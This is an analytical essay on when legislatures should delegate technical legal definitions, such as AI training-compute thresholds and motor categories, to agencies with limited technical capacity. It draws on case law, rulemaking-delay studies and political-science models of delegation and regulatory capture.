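# Delegating technical definitions to agencies with little technical capacity

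## Who defines a technical term in law, and how the definition is changed

A technical definition in a law determines which products, systems or companies the law covers. Laws on medical devices, deepfakes and supercomputers all need one. A legislature can write the definition into the statute or delegate all or part of the job to a government agency. The usual argument for delegation is that an agency knows the technology better than legislators do and can revise a rule faster than they can pass a bill. Both are often true, but some agencies given this task employ few people who can judge the technical question, and some take years to produce a first version.

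Two recent laws on artificial intelligence (AI) differ in who sets the technical threshold. California's legislature set it in a statute on "frontier models" enacted in September 2025. The statute defines these as broadly trained, general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). South Korea's National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2024 that requires companies to take extra safety measures for AI systems above a certain amount of training computation. The Assembly left that amount to a Presidential Decree, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* explains. The science ministry published a draft decree in September 2025. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework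 Act* (2026), one day before the law took effect.

The Korean threshold is also 10^26, the same as California's. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists two further conditions, state-of-the-art technology and a potential for broad impact on fundamental rights. If the threshold proves wrong, California's legislature has to pass a new bill, while Korea's government can issue a new decree.

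### Five designs

California's number and Korea's blank are two of five designs open to a legislature.

The simplest arrangement is to fix the definition in the statute, so that only the legislature can change it. Congress did this in 1992 when it directed the Department of Energy (DOE) to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". It defined these motors partly by reference to MG1-1987, a standard from the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), a trade body. DOE's *Energy Conservation Program* (2026), a notice that reviews the motor standards, still uses that definition, including the reference to the 1987 edition. Congress could have let the definition change with the NEMA standard. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining “Frontier AI”*, point out that a statute may adopt an outside standard together with its future versions, as the legal definition of "drug"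 does with the United States Pharmacopoeia. An agency cannot do this in a regulation and has to name one edition.

California's frontier statute fixes its definitions in the text, but it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether and how to update terms such as "frontier model". Only the legislature can act on the recommendations. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by rule.

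Congress wrote a default definition into the CHIPS Act of 2022 and let an agency amend it. The Act pays companies to build semiconductor factories in the United States and limits what they may then build in countries such as China, with looser limits for older, "legacy" chips. For logic chips, the default definition of "legacy" is the 28-nanometre generation or older, according to the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Secretary of Commerce can use public notices to add other chips to the category, but not to remove any, and *15 CFR 231.401* (2023) requires a new notice at least every two years. The EU AI Act also sets a default threshold for training computation, which the European Commission may amend.

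In full express delegation, the legislature puts a term in the statute and instructs an agency to define it. For example, the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report a "covered cyber incident" within 72 hours. Congress set that deadline itself, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes, and left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), including which companies and which incidents count. The rule was due in October 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025) reported the first postponement, and by the summer of 2026 the agency was aiming for September, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). That September, Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes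 Ahead* (2026) still described the definitions as proposals. Part of the delay came from industry. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that companies had objected that the proposed definition would flood CISA with reports of low-impact incidents.

When a legislature leaves a term vague and does not delegate its definition, the agency often issues guidance, a published reading of the law that does not bind courts or companies as a rule does. Korea's AI law leaves "high-impact AI" to guidance in this way, although it expressly delegates another technical question. The translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) lists areas such as energy supply, hiring and loan assessment, and requires that the system also have the potential to significantly affect life, safety or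 fundamental rights. The law does not explain how to judge "significantly", but the ministry's guidelines give criteria for each sector. According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, a system generally falls outside the category in many sectors if a person with real authority reviews its output and makes the final decision. A company that is unsure can ask the ministry to confirm its status, but the answer does not bind a court.

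### Technical capacity and rule quality

Technical capacity is an agency's ability to judge technical questions on its own. Outsiders can gauge it by the technical posts the agency has filled, its budget for technical work, whether it runs its own tests, and whether it can get data from companies. Each sign is imperfect. A budget can pay for the wrong experts, and an agency may not use its legal power to demand data. Korea's ministry, for example, can inspect companies on site and compel them to hand over data, but it has put off most investigations for at least the law's first year.

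Even an agency with many engineers can depend on industry for information about the market. The Department of Energy has much more technical capacity than most agencies that define technical terms. It writes the official test procedures for motors and can require information from manufacturers. But when it decided in 2010 which motors counted as "general purpose", it relied on manufacturers' catalogues and on shipment data that NEMA had collected from its members, as the Fourth Circuit's *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2011) recounts.

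Capacity matters here for its effect on rule quality, and four tests of that will do.

- Coverage: does the definition take in what the legislature was aiming at, and leave out the rest?
- Usability: can a company, and someone checking on the company, tell whether the definition applies?
- Survival in court: does the definition stand when somebody sues?
- Currency: does it keep up with the technology?

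California's legislature spelled out much of what makes a definition usable. When the Department of Technology gives its advice, it must consider whether developers can know before training a model that the law will cover them, how simple it is to determine coverage, and whether someone other than the developer can verify the result.

The motor definition is fairly usable, since anyone can look up whether a motor meets MG1-1987, but it excludes enclosed motors, which some groups regard as a significant part of the market. The 1987 edition defines a general-purpose motor as having an open housing, which lets outside air through to cool it. Later editions also include enclosed motors. When the environmental group Earthjustice urged DOE to regulate enclosed motors too, the department declined because it agreed with NEMA that the 1987 edition governed the whole definition.

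### Training compute

The newest definitions face the same tension between usability and coverage, and many depend on a single quantity, training compute. An AI model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the errors and adjusts the parameters slightly. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and one such operation on numbers with a decimal point is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros), and 10,000 such chips running without pause would need about 116 days.

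FLOP measures total computation, while FLOPS (FLOP per second) measures speed. Eichen gives the Korean threshold in operations per second, but the draft decree, as translated in Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, refers to cumulative computation.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on the US law of such definitions, explains why legislators like to use training compute. Developers can estimate it before training starts, others can check it, and more of it has tended to produce more capable models. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, and a fixed threshold starts to miss models the legislature meant to cover. Measuring capability directly would avoid this, but nobody can do that until the model exists, and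 good tests of general ability are hard to build. A compute threshold is therefore about as usable as a definition gets, but somebody has to keep updating it so that it still covers the intended models.

### How an agency changes a rule

In the United States that updating normally goes through notice and comment, the procedure that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 prescribes for most binding rules. It runs roughly like this:

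1. The agency studies the question, sometimes after a public request for information, and drafts a proposal.
2. If the rule is economically significant, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the draft. It usually does so again before the final version. Review typically adds several months.
3. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments from anyone.
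4. The agency reads the comments, revises the text and writes answers to the objections.
5. It publishes the final rule, which generally takes effect 30 to 60 days later.

Several agencies estimate that the whole process takes from six months to more than four years, according to Van Arsdale and Frazier. The agencies' internal estimates put the average at about three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration and a year and a half at the Department of Transportation. Small changes to a definition may go faster.

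DOE worked on its motor standards for more than three years before the formal notice-and-comment stage, which took less than four months. It took its first formal step in July 2006, published a document on the scope of the rule in 2007, and issued the proposal in November 2009 and the final rule in March 2010. Most manufacturers then had until March 2015 to comply, 23 years after Congress had written the definition. In a later review, most of the delay came after the proposal. DOE asked for information in April 2022, proposed in February 2023 to leave the standards unchanged, and received three written comments. It took another three years to make that decision final.

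An agency can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause", when following them would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The courts accept this in some routine cases as well as in emergencies. In *Riverbend Farms* (1992) a federal appeals court let the Department of Agriculture go on setting weekly limits on crop sales without full notice, because the department could not predict markets and weather a month ahead. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on advanced chips bound for China. A statutory deadline is not good cause in itself, though a very tight one might be. Congress can also write a faster procedure into a particular law, for instance by letting an agency issue a rule first and take comments afterwards, but it has added steps for some of the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection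 rules.

Amending a statute takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Congress has no deadline to act, so a definition can go without revision indefinitely. But a statutory definition is more durable than a regulatory one. A company can challenge a regulation by arguing that the agency exceeded its powers or explained itself badly, and neither argument works against a statute. Congress can try to combine this durability with easier revision by putting a general definition in the statute and a more detailed one in a regulation.

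An agency can define a term quickly through guidance, which it can generally issue or withdraw without notice and comment, so it can update the definition as the technology changes. But a company may disregard guidance and argue in court for a different reading of the statute, so an agency that relies on it is counting on companies to comply rather than litigate.

### *Loper Bright* and the small electric motor

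The outcome of a legal dispute over a definition depends on how much weight the court gives to the agency's view. From 1984 to 2024, courts in the United States gave it a great deal of weight under the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision. A judge first asked whether Congress had settled the precise question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading from the agency, even if the judge would have read the statute differently.

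The statutory definition of a small electric motor has two parts. The motor must be a "NEMA general purpose alternating current single-speed induction motor", and its frame must have a two-digit number under MG1-1987. The frame number is the height of the shaft's centre above the motor's feet, in inches, multiplied by 16, so a frame 56 motor has its shaft 3.5 inches up. Neither part mentions power. DOE's 2010 standards covered motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower, and NEMA sued. It argued that the tables in MG1-1987 treat motors as small only up to 1 horsepower, and only up to 0.5 or 0.75 for some slower designs. DOE pointed to catalogues and shipment data in which larger motors with two-digit frames appeared as general purpose. The challenge threatened the whole rule, because DOE had counted the larger motors' energy savings when it decided that standards were worthwhile.

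Two of the three judges who heard the case at the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with DOE. They concluded that the statute did not unambiguously contain NEMA's limit and that DOE's reading was permissible, without having to find that it was the best one.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Under an older case, *Skidmore*, they may still give an agency's view as much weight as its reasoning and consistency deserve. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* uses the motor case as an example. It concludes that DOE would have a harder time defending its definition today, because Congress authorised the department to set standards and test procedures for small electric motors but never expressly authorised it to define them.

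The majority's textual arguments could still support DOE's reading as the best one, not just a permissible one. For example, Congress wrote an explicit horsepower range for larger motors into the same act but none for small motors. DOE's record on consistency is less helpful. It reached its view 14 years after the statute, and it had observed in a 2007 document that MG1-1987 lists small induction motors only up to 1 horsepower.

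Congress can still let an agency define a term in a statute. The Supreme Court wrote in the ruling that some statutes expressly delegate this power, and that courts must respect the delegation. It gave two examples. One statute exempts workers who provide "companionship services" from parts of labour law, as the Secretary of Labor defines those words. Another requires notice of defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines that phrase. In such cases the court checks that the agency has stayed within the power it was given and reasoned properly. Drafters who believe the common misreading, that Congress can no longer delegate definitions, would give up a useful tool. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook for people who draft AI laws, makes this mistake when it tells legislators that they must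 get definitions right in the statute because they "can no longer confer this responsibility to executive agencies".

Opponents of *Chevron* read *Loper Bright* the same way. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that welcomed the end of deference, says that review of true delegations continues as before. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), in a brief to the Supreme Court, agrees that Congress can specifically delegate the power to define statutory terms. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent warned that courts would now play a commanding role in deciding "[w]hat rules are going to constrain the development of A.I." *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* considers this warning somewhat overstated, because Congress can still delegate definitions to agencies.

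Judges still disagree about how clearly Congress must delegate the power to define a term. Judge Bush of the Sixth Circuit has argued that a delegation must connect to a specific term or provision, and that a general power to "prescribe necessary rules" is too loose (Walker and Corcoran, 2026, *A Bright Spot for Lawyers Seeking to Build on Loper Bright*). Other judges have found delegations more readily. A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit held that Congress had given DOE some discretion over what counts as a "performance characteristic" of a gas appliance, a term in the same energy statute as the motor definition. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling in June 2026, after the government had changed sides and agreed with industry (Holland & Knight, 2026), so the order is weak evidence of how the justices would have decided the question.

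Agencies have both won and lost in court since 2024. The Eighth Circuit struck down a technical factor that DOE used to convert electric-car efficiency into petroleum terms, relying repeatedly on *Loper Bright*, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2025). But the Justice Department said in January 2026 that appeals courts have mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes (Lucero, 2026, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*). The department defends those readings in court, so it has an interest in saying this. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that a rule upheld under *Chevron* in one region may face a new challenge from a different party in another.

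Guidance carries the least weight under the new approach. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Can There Still Be “Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright”?* describes a proposal by the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson that courts sometimes treat a vague term as implicitly giving the agency power to draw the line, but typically not when the agency has stated its view only in a non-binding form.

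### Two constitutional limits

Even an express delegation has limits. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim power over a matter of great economic or political significance. A definition that brought a whole industry under regulation might qualify. The obvious protection is for Congress to instruct the agency to define the particular term, although *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* cautions that a very broad instruction could still invite a challenge.

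Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand over its legislative power, but it may let an agency make rules if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The test is lenient, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court kept the existing test, though many lawyers had expected the justices to tighten it. It voted six to three to uphold a telephone-subsidy fund whose size Congress had left to the Federal Communications Commission. Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power. It generally need not give any direction for defining a minor technical term, but it must give substantial guidance for a definition at the centre of a scheme that could affect the national economy.

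## What research says about delegating to weak agencies

Courts give Congress broad room to delegate a definition, so Congress usually has to decide on nonlegal grounds whether it should. Political scientists have studied that choice for more than forty years. In *Delegation and Lobbying*, Groll and O'Halloran (2025) trace the question to Morris Fiorina, who asked in 1982 why a legislature that cares about policy would let an agency make it.

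### The standard argument

Research on delegation usually compares a legislature to a firm that can make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. Writing detailed law takes up legislators' time, and their committees often know too little or trade favours with one another. Delegating saves effort but gives up some control, because an agency has its own aims and also answers to the president, the courts and interest groups. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, argue that Congress delegates until the drawbacks of delegating further outweigh those of writing the law itself. They expect it to delegate airline safety because the subject is technical, politicians get blamed for a crash but little credit for a safe year, and almost everyone in government wants the same result. Congress keeps tax law for itself because it wins support by writing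 tax breaks for particular industries.

On this account, a legislature should delegate when the agency knows more than it does and has roughly the same aims. Political scientists call the second condition the ally principle, under which a legislature should choose the agency whose aims are closest to its own and give it more freedom the closer those aims are. John Huber and Charles Shipan, in *Deliberate Discretion* (2002), added that a legislature needs its own time and staff to write a detailed law. It also has less need of detail if courts or other institutions will correct an agency that departs from the legislature's aims.

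Epstein and O'Halloran tested their theory on 257 major US laws from 1947 to 1992. They calculated the share of each law's main provisions that gave discretion to the executive branch, then subtracted an allowance for constraints such as time limits and compulsory hearings. On the resulting scale from 0 to 1, the average law scored 0.18. Twenty-five laws scored zero, several of them tax acts, and only nine scored above 0.5. Scores were about 0.04 lower when the president's party did not control both chambers of Congress. They were higher on subjects whose committees held many hearings, their proxy for technical complexity.

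These are correlations involving the subject of the law and the party balance. The test did not measure how much the agency knew, because Epstein and O'Halloran assumed that the executive branch either has experts or can hire them. This gap is common in the literature. *Bureaucratic Autonomy and the Policymaking Capacity of United States Agencies, 1998–2021* reports that theories of delegation explain delegation by the agency's expertise, but that scholars have failed to test these theories with measures of staff characteristics.

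### Agencies that miss their target

The standard models also assume that an agency gets the policy it aims for. John Huber and Nolan McCarty dropped this assumption in *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004). They modelled governments with weak agencies and concluded that the standard principles of delegation no longer hold there. In a companion chapter, *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, they use the same mechanism in a model with a president who can veto bills. They define capacity as the likelihood that officials' actions have the intended results. For example, a senior official may set a limit on imports, but the staff at the docks may let in too much or too little.

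The model runs in this order:

1. The legislature passes a law that sets a lower and an upper limit on policy, and the president signs or vetoes it.
2. The agency, which has a preferred policy of its own, aims at some policy. It may aim outside the limits.
3. Chance moves the result away from the aim. Small misses are likelier than large ones, and the largest possible miss, written Ω (omega), measures how weak the agency is.
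4. If the result lies outside the limits, the legislature catches the breach with some probability and the agency pays a penalty.

The legislature sees the result of an agency's action but not what the agency intended. It may therefore punish an agency that tried to comply and failed, and it cannot punish one that ignored the law but stayed within its limits by luck.

Suppose the agency prefers a policy above the upper limit. Aiming well inside the limit is safe, but each small step towards its own preference makes a breach more likely. Close to the limit, a small step raises the risk a lot for a precise agency, because its results land near its aim. A weak agency's results scatter so widely that the same step hardly changes the odds of a breach, so the same penalty does much less to deter it.

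When the expected penalty is modest, a law can pull an agency's aim away from its own preference by at most P/(2sΩ). Here P is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, s is the chance that the agency's action decides the outcome without a court or politician stepping in, and Ω is the furthest the agency's action can miss its aim. If Ω doubles, the maximum pull halves.

In an invented example, the penalty is 10, the chance of detection is 0.1, s is 0.9, and the agency prefers a threshold one unit higher than the legislature does. If the largest miss is 1, a law can move the agency's aim about 0.56 of the way back to the legislature's preferred threshold. If the largest miss is 2, a law can move it only 0.28 of the way.

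Huber and McCarty call this the compliance effect and distinguish it from the simpler efficiency effect, which is that a weak agency's errors make any new programme less valuable. When a legislature amends an existing programme, only the compliance effect remains, because the same agency would make the same errors with or without the amendment.

The standard advice is for a legislature to set tight limits on an agency whose aims differ from its own, but a weak agency may respond by giving up on compliance, because it expects to breach the limits often whatever it does. The legislature then has to allow it more latitude than it would allow a capable agency with the same preferences. Detailed instructions will also do little to steer an agency that cannot predict which companies its definition will cover. Heavier penalties help in the model, although some would fall on officials who had tried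 to comply.

In Huber and McCarty's example, a Democratic legislature should still want Republican officials to be competent, because competence makes it possible for the two sides to strike bargains that both prefer to the existing policy.

The 2004 article concludes that politicians in countries with weak agencies have little incentive to reform either the agencies or the courts, so the weakness persists. This may be too pessimistic for places where branches of government compete. In *Civil Service Reform in U.S. States*, Ash, Morelli and Vannoni argue that divided government is a key trigger of reform, because legislators who disagree with the governor have more to gain from officials the governor does not control.

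Huber and McCarty's own historical evidence is only suggestive. In the ten years before the federal Civil Service Reform Act of 1883, each Congress made an average of about 240 changes to the United States Code. In the following decade the average was about 340. By 1920, when merit rules covered some 80 percent of the federal workforce, the figure had passed 1,300. Legislation and merit coverage rose together, but Huber and McCarty say that this does not establish a causal link, and a growing economy gave Congress many other reasons to legislate.

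The model leaves out agency expertise and the regulated industry, both of which matter for technical definitions. It assumes that politicians and officials know equally well which policies will work, which removes the main reason for delegating.

### An illustration: drift against error

None of these models quantifies the benefit of faster updating. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a law covers AI models above a compute threshold, and the right threshold moves by d orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year as the technology changes. Somebody resets the legal threshold to the right value every T years. It is off by d × t orders of magnitude t years after each reset. Squaring the error, so that large misses count for more, and averaging over the cycle gives d²T²/3.

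This comparison assumes that the legislature resets the threshold correctly every six years, while an agency resets it more often but makes mistakes. The agency has a constant bias, b, and a random error of typical size e, which together add b² + e² to its score (lower is better). The last two columns give the score from ageing alone and, in brackets, the largest value of b² + e² at which delegation still scores better.

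| Drift per year (d) | Statute, reset every 6 years | Agency, every 2 years | Agency, every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.33 (2.67) | 1.33 (1.67) |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.01 (0.11) | 0.05 (0.07) |

With fast drift and a two-year cycle, the agency would do better than the statute even with a pure bias of 1.6 orders of magnitude, meaning a threshold about 40 times too high. With slow drift, a bias of a little over a factor of two makes the statute better. An incompetent agency is therefore easier to justify for a fast-moving technology, provided that it actually updates faster than the statute.

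Adding only b² assumes that the bias is unrelated to the direction of the drift. That is doubtful for compute thresholds, because better algorithms push the right threshold down and companies generally want a higher one. If the agency's threshold is too high and the right value is falling, the two errors compound, and the score rises by a further b × d × T. In the fast case with a two-year cycle, the largest tolerable bias then falls from 1.6 orders of magnitude to 1.2, or from a factor of about 43 to a factor of 16.

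The example favors the statute by assuming that the legislature never makes a mistake. Congress wrote exact numbers into the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930, and Epstein and O'Halloran quote an account in which the industries themselves largely worked out those numbers. If a legislature and an agency are both biased, the same companies may have influenced them.

The example also treats b and e as unrelated, but in Huber and McCarty's model, an agency that makes larger random errors is harder to hold to the legislature's aims, so its bias can grow too. Squared error penalizes thresholds equally for being too low or too high by the same amount, although the first burdens small developers and the second lets risky models through. Companies may also respond to a threshold by building models just under it, which no averaging formula captures.

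Definitions written in words also become outdated, but suddenly rather than gradually. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, describes how this happened to the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become standard household appliances and wrote a detailed definition of "digital musical recording" around them. The definition excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the act did not cover the device because the player copied music from a hard drive. The court acknowledged that its ruling would largely gut the act. The definition had looked adequate until MP3 players appeared, and an agency with power to amend it could have updated it by changing a few words.

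### How long agencies take

The case for delegation in the example depends on the agency's update cycle, and there is more evidence on that than on anything else here. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined 16 rules picked at random from the major and other significant rules that four agencies finished between January 2006 and May 2008. The agencies were the Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The rules took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. GAO warns that the sample does not represent all agencies or all rules. It also includes only finished rules, so it leaves out any that an agency abandoned.

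A count by the advocacy group Public Citizen gives a somewhat shorter average. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that an economically significant rule takes about two and a half years from its first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda, and almost four years at EPA. Rules that began with an advance notice, an extra round of comment before the proposal, took more than four years. These figures don't show whether the extra round slows agencies down or whether they use it for the hardest rules.

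Many administrative lawyers believe that rulemaking has "ossified", an argument Thomas McGarity made in a widely cited 1992 article. They argue that since the mid-1970s the courts, the White House and Congress have each added checks to the process, until agencies either take too long to make the rules they need or avoid making rules at all.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee have tested the claim three times and found little support for it. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), they used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. They found that agencies issued a sizeable number of rules fairly quickly, and that procedural requirements might even speed up a rule, though this effect fades or reverses as a proposal gets older.

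That study began after ossification had supposedly set in, so it had no earlier period for comparison. For *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Yackee and Yackee collected every notice-and-comment rule that the Department of the Interior proposed or issued from 1950 to 1990. They compared the years up to 1975 with the years after on the number of rules, how many proposals became final, how long they took, and whether the department turned to informal substitutes. They found the evidence for serious or widespread ossification mixed at best and relatively weak overall.

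Many technology laws now originate in state government. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states, and the answers suggested that state agencies issue many rules and do so quickly. Agency leaders are well placed to know this, but they were also describing their own performance.

Other researchers have studied whether particular checks slow or impede agencies. A review in Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend recent scholarship, describes two such studies. Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong's 1992 study of 150 EPA rules found almost no association between White House review and how long a rule took. William Jordan's 2000 study of 71 court cases concluded that judicial review did not significantly impede agencies in pursuing their goals.

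In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), the administrative law scholar Richard Pierce objected to the Yackees' dataset, the period they chose and their yardstick. Judging whether agencies are quick requires a standard for how quick they should be. Pierce proposed relying on experts in each agency's subject, a great many of whom regard delay as a serious problem.

Both sides can be right because they measure different things. The Yackees count all kinds of rules, including many routine ones. An agency that issues hundreds of routine rules a year may still take a decade to finish one that an industry opposes. A definition that decides which companies a law covers is more likely to be opposed than routine, so GAO's four years is the better guess for a first version. Later revisions could go faster if they change only a number, though the Energy Department took nearly four years just to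 decide not to change its motor standards.

### What short staffing does

Evidence on staffing is much thinner, partly because agencies could give GAO little systematic data on the staff hours and contract money that went into individual rules. Two agencies had tried to track staff time but were struggling to get reliable numbers. Without these records, it is hard to tell whether rules written by fewer people are worse.

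Alexander Bolton, Rachel Potter and Sharece Thrower (2016) found in *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* that the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs took longer to review rules when it had fewer staff and more work. How quickly a weak agency can update its rules therefore depends on that office's staffing as well as its own. The finding is a correlation, and the office is also likely to be busy when rules are more contentious, which could itself slow reviews. The finding also covers only delay, which is one part of quality. In GAO's sample, the office's reviews led to changes in 10 of 12 rules, about half of them in the text of the regulation itself. A rushed review would presumably catch less.

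Staff numbers may matter less than how the staff are organised. Steinbacher and Steinebach, in *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities*, compare democracies and policy sectors and find that governments generally make more policy than their agencies can carry out. The gap is smaller where policymakers help carry out policy and where those who carry it out can easily report their concerns to policymakers. An agency that both defines a term and enforces the law that uses it has an advantage, because it soon finds out which products its definition fails to classify. These findings are associations, and well-run governments probably have both good communication and a small gap for other reasons.

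The evidence in these studies concerns the speed of review and the general burden on agencies. It does not directly show that better-staffed agencies write better definitions, though the claim is plausible and Huber and McCarty's theory supports it.

### How industry moves a rule

Groll and O'Halloran model an agency that proposes a rule and a regulated industry that then tries to weaken it through analyses and testimony, pressure on politicians, or threats to sue. These efforts cost the industry money and burden the agency, whose officials have to respond. The agency anticipates this when it writes its proposal.

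On a scale of strictness where the industry wants 0 and the agency wants 10, the final rule falls short of 10 by k/(2c), where k is the burden each unit of lobbying places on the agency and c measures how expensive lobbying is for the industry. With k = 4 and c = 1, the final rule ends up at 8. If lobbying becomes five times cheaper, so that c = 0.2, the shortfall is 10 and the rule ends up at 0. The industry then doesn't lobby, because the threat of lobbying has already led the agency to set the rule the industry wants. Groll and O'Halloran offer this as a convenient definition of capture.

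The ally principle fails in this model too, for a different reason from Huber and McCarty's. A Congress that wants a strictness of 10 and expects lobbying to reduce it by 2 should choose an agency that wants 12. The model assumes a fully competent agency, so it doesn't directly cover weak ones, but a small staff would presumably find each threat of litigation or long file of objections harder to handle. That would mean a higher k and a larger shortfall.

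Groll and O'Halloran also observe that an agency short of expertise or resources may in effect hand its rule-making power to the industry. The Energy Department's use of the motor makers' shipment data was a mild example.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) covers more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and compares what commenters asked for with how each rule changed between proposal and final version. Agencies tended to move towards what business commenters wanted, but did not appear to move towards the wishes of other interest groups. Business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments.

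Comparing drafts is a strength of the design because it ties the comments to a change in the text, but it cannot show that the comments caused the change. Business groups may comment most where a proposal contains mistakes, and an agency that corrects a mistake looks the same in the data as one that gives in to the groups.

In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Industry submitted about 81 percent of the comments on the proposals, and public interest groups about 4 percent. Before the proposals appeared, industry had on average about 170 times as many recorded contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. Most of the significant changes that EPA made after the comment period weakened the rules.

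These figures describe one programme, in which a rule typically applied to a single industry whose companies knew their own plants in detail, so a large imbalance was to be expected. The finding about early contacts matters more for definitions, because an agency has usually settled which products or companies to cover by the time it publishes a proposal. A study that compares the proposal with the final rule, like the Yackees', misses any influence before that point.

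### Information capture and the problem of proof

Wagner had already offered an explanation for such imbalances in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). Information capture is her term for using excessive information, and the burden of processing it, to gain control over a rule, which requires no bribe or promise of a job. US administrative law lets anyone file as much material as they like. An agency that ignores a significant comment risks losing in court, and a company that leaves a point out of its comments may be unable to raise it later. Companies therefore have good reason to file everything, and the agency has to work through it all.

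The volume of submissions drives out other participants. An environmental group with two scientists cannot check thousands of pages on every rule, so it drops out of most rulemakings, and the agency hears from only one side. Officials also learn to settle technical disputes with industry before the formal process starts, because that takes less work than answering objections afterwards. Wagner therefore proposes that the law give participants a reason to filter what they send.

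On this account, an agency with low technical capacity is vulnerable because it has fewer people to read the filings and fewer who could tell an important objection from padding. But industry information is often true and necessary, and an agency that shut it out would write worse definitions. Formal models of lobbying mostly treat the transfer of expertise as a benefit. Groll and O'Halloran describe work by Sean Gailmard and John Patty in which an agency accepts a degree of capture in exchange for that information, since firms share what they know more readily with an agency whose preferences are close to theirs.

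Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think that scholars and journalists allege capture far too easily. They define capture as the consistent or repeated direction of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the intent and action of the industry. To establish it, a researcher has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted effectively to bring it about. Few studies do all of this. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good.

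By this standard, neither the Yackees' study nor the EPA study proves capture. Both show industry activity and rules moving in the industry's direction, but neither has an independent measure of the rule that the public interest required, so a reader cannot tell undue influence from good advice. The standard is also in tension with Groll and O'Halloran's definition. If the threat of lobbying is enough, the most thoroughly captured agency will have a thin docket and no record of pressure, so a researcher looking for the industry's actions will find very few.

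An agency can also favour a company without being captured in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* describes a model by the economist Clare Leaver in which a regulator cares about making the right decision and looking competent to an outside evaluator, such as a future employer or the press. Only a company that loses has reason to complain in public and draw attention to the regulator's mistakes, so a regulator who is unsure of their own judgement can keep the company quiet by deciding in its favour.

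Leaver's model suggests that the usual remedies, limits on meetings with industry or on officials taking industry jobs, would do little about an official who fears public criticism. Staff who can test a company's claims, and defend a narrow or broad definition when the company attacks it, would help more.

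## Export limits on supercomputers in the 1990s and 2000s

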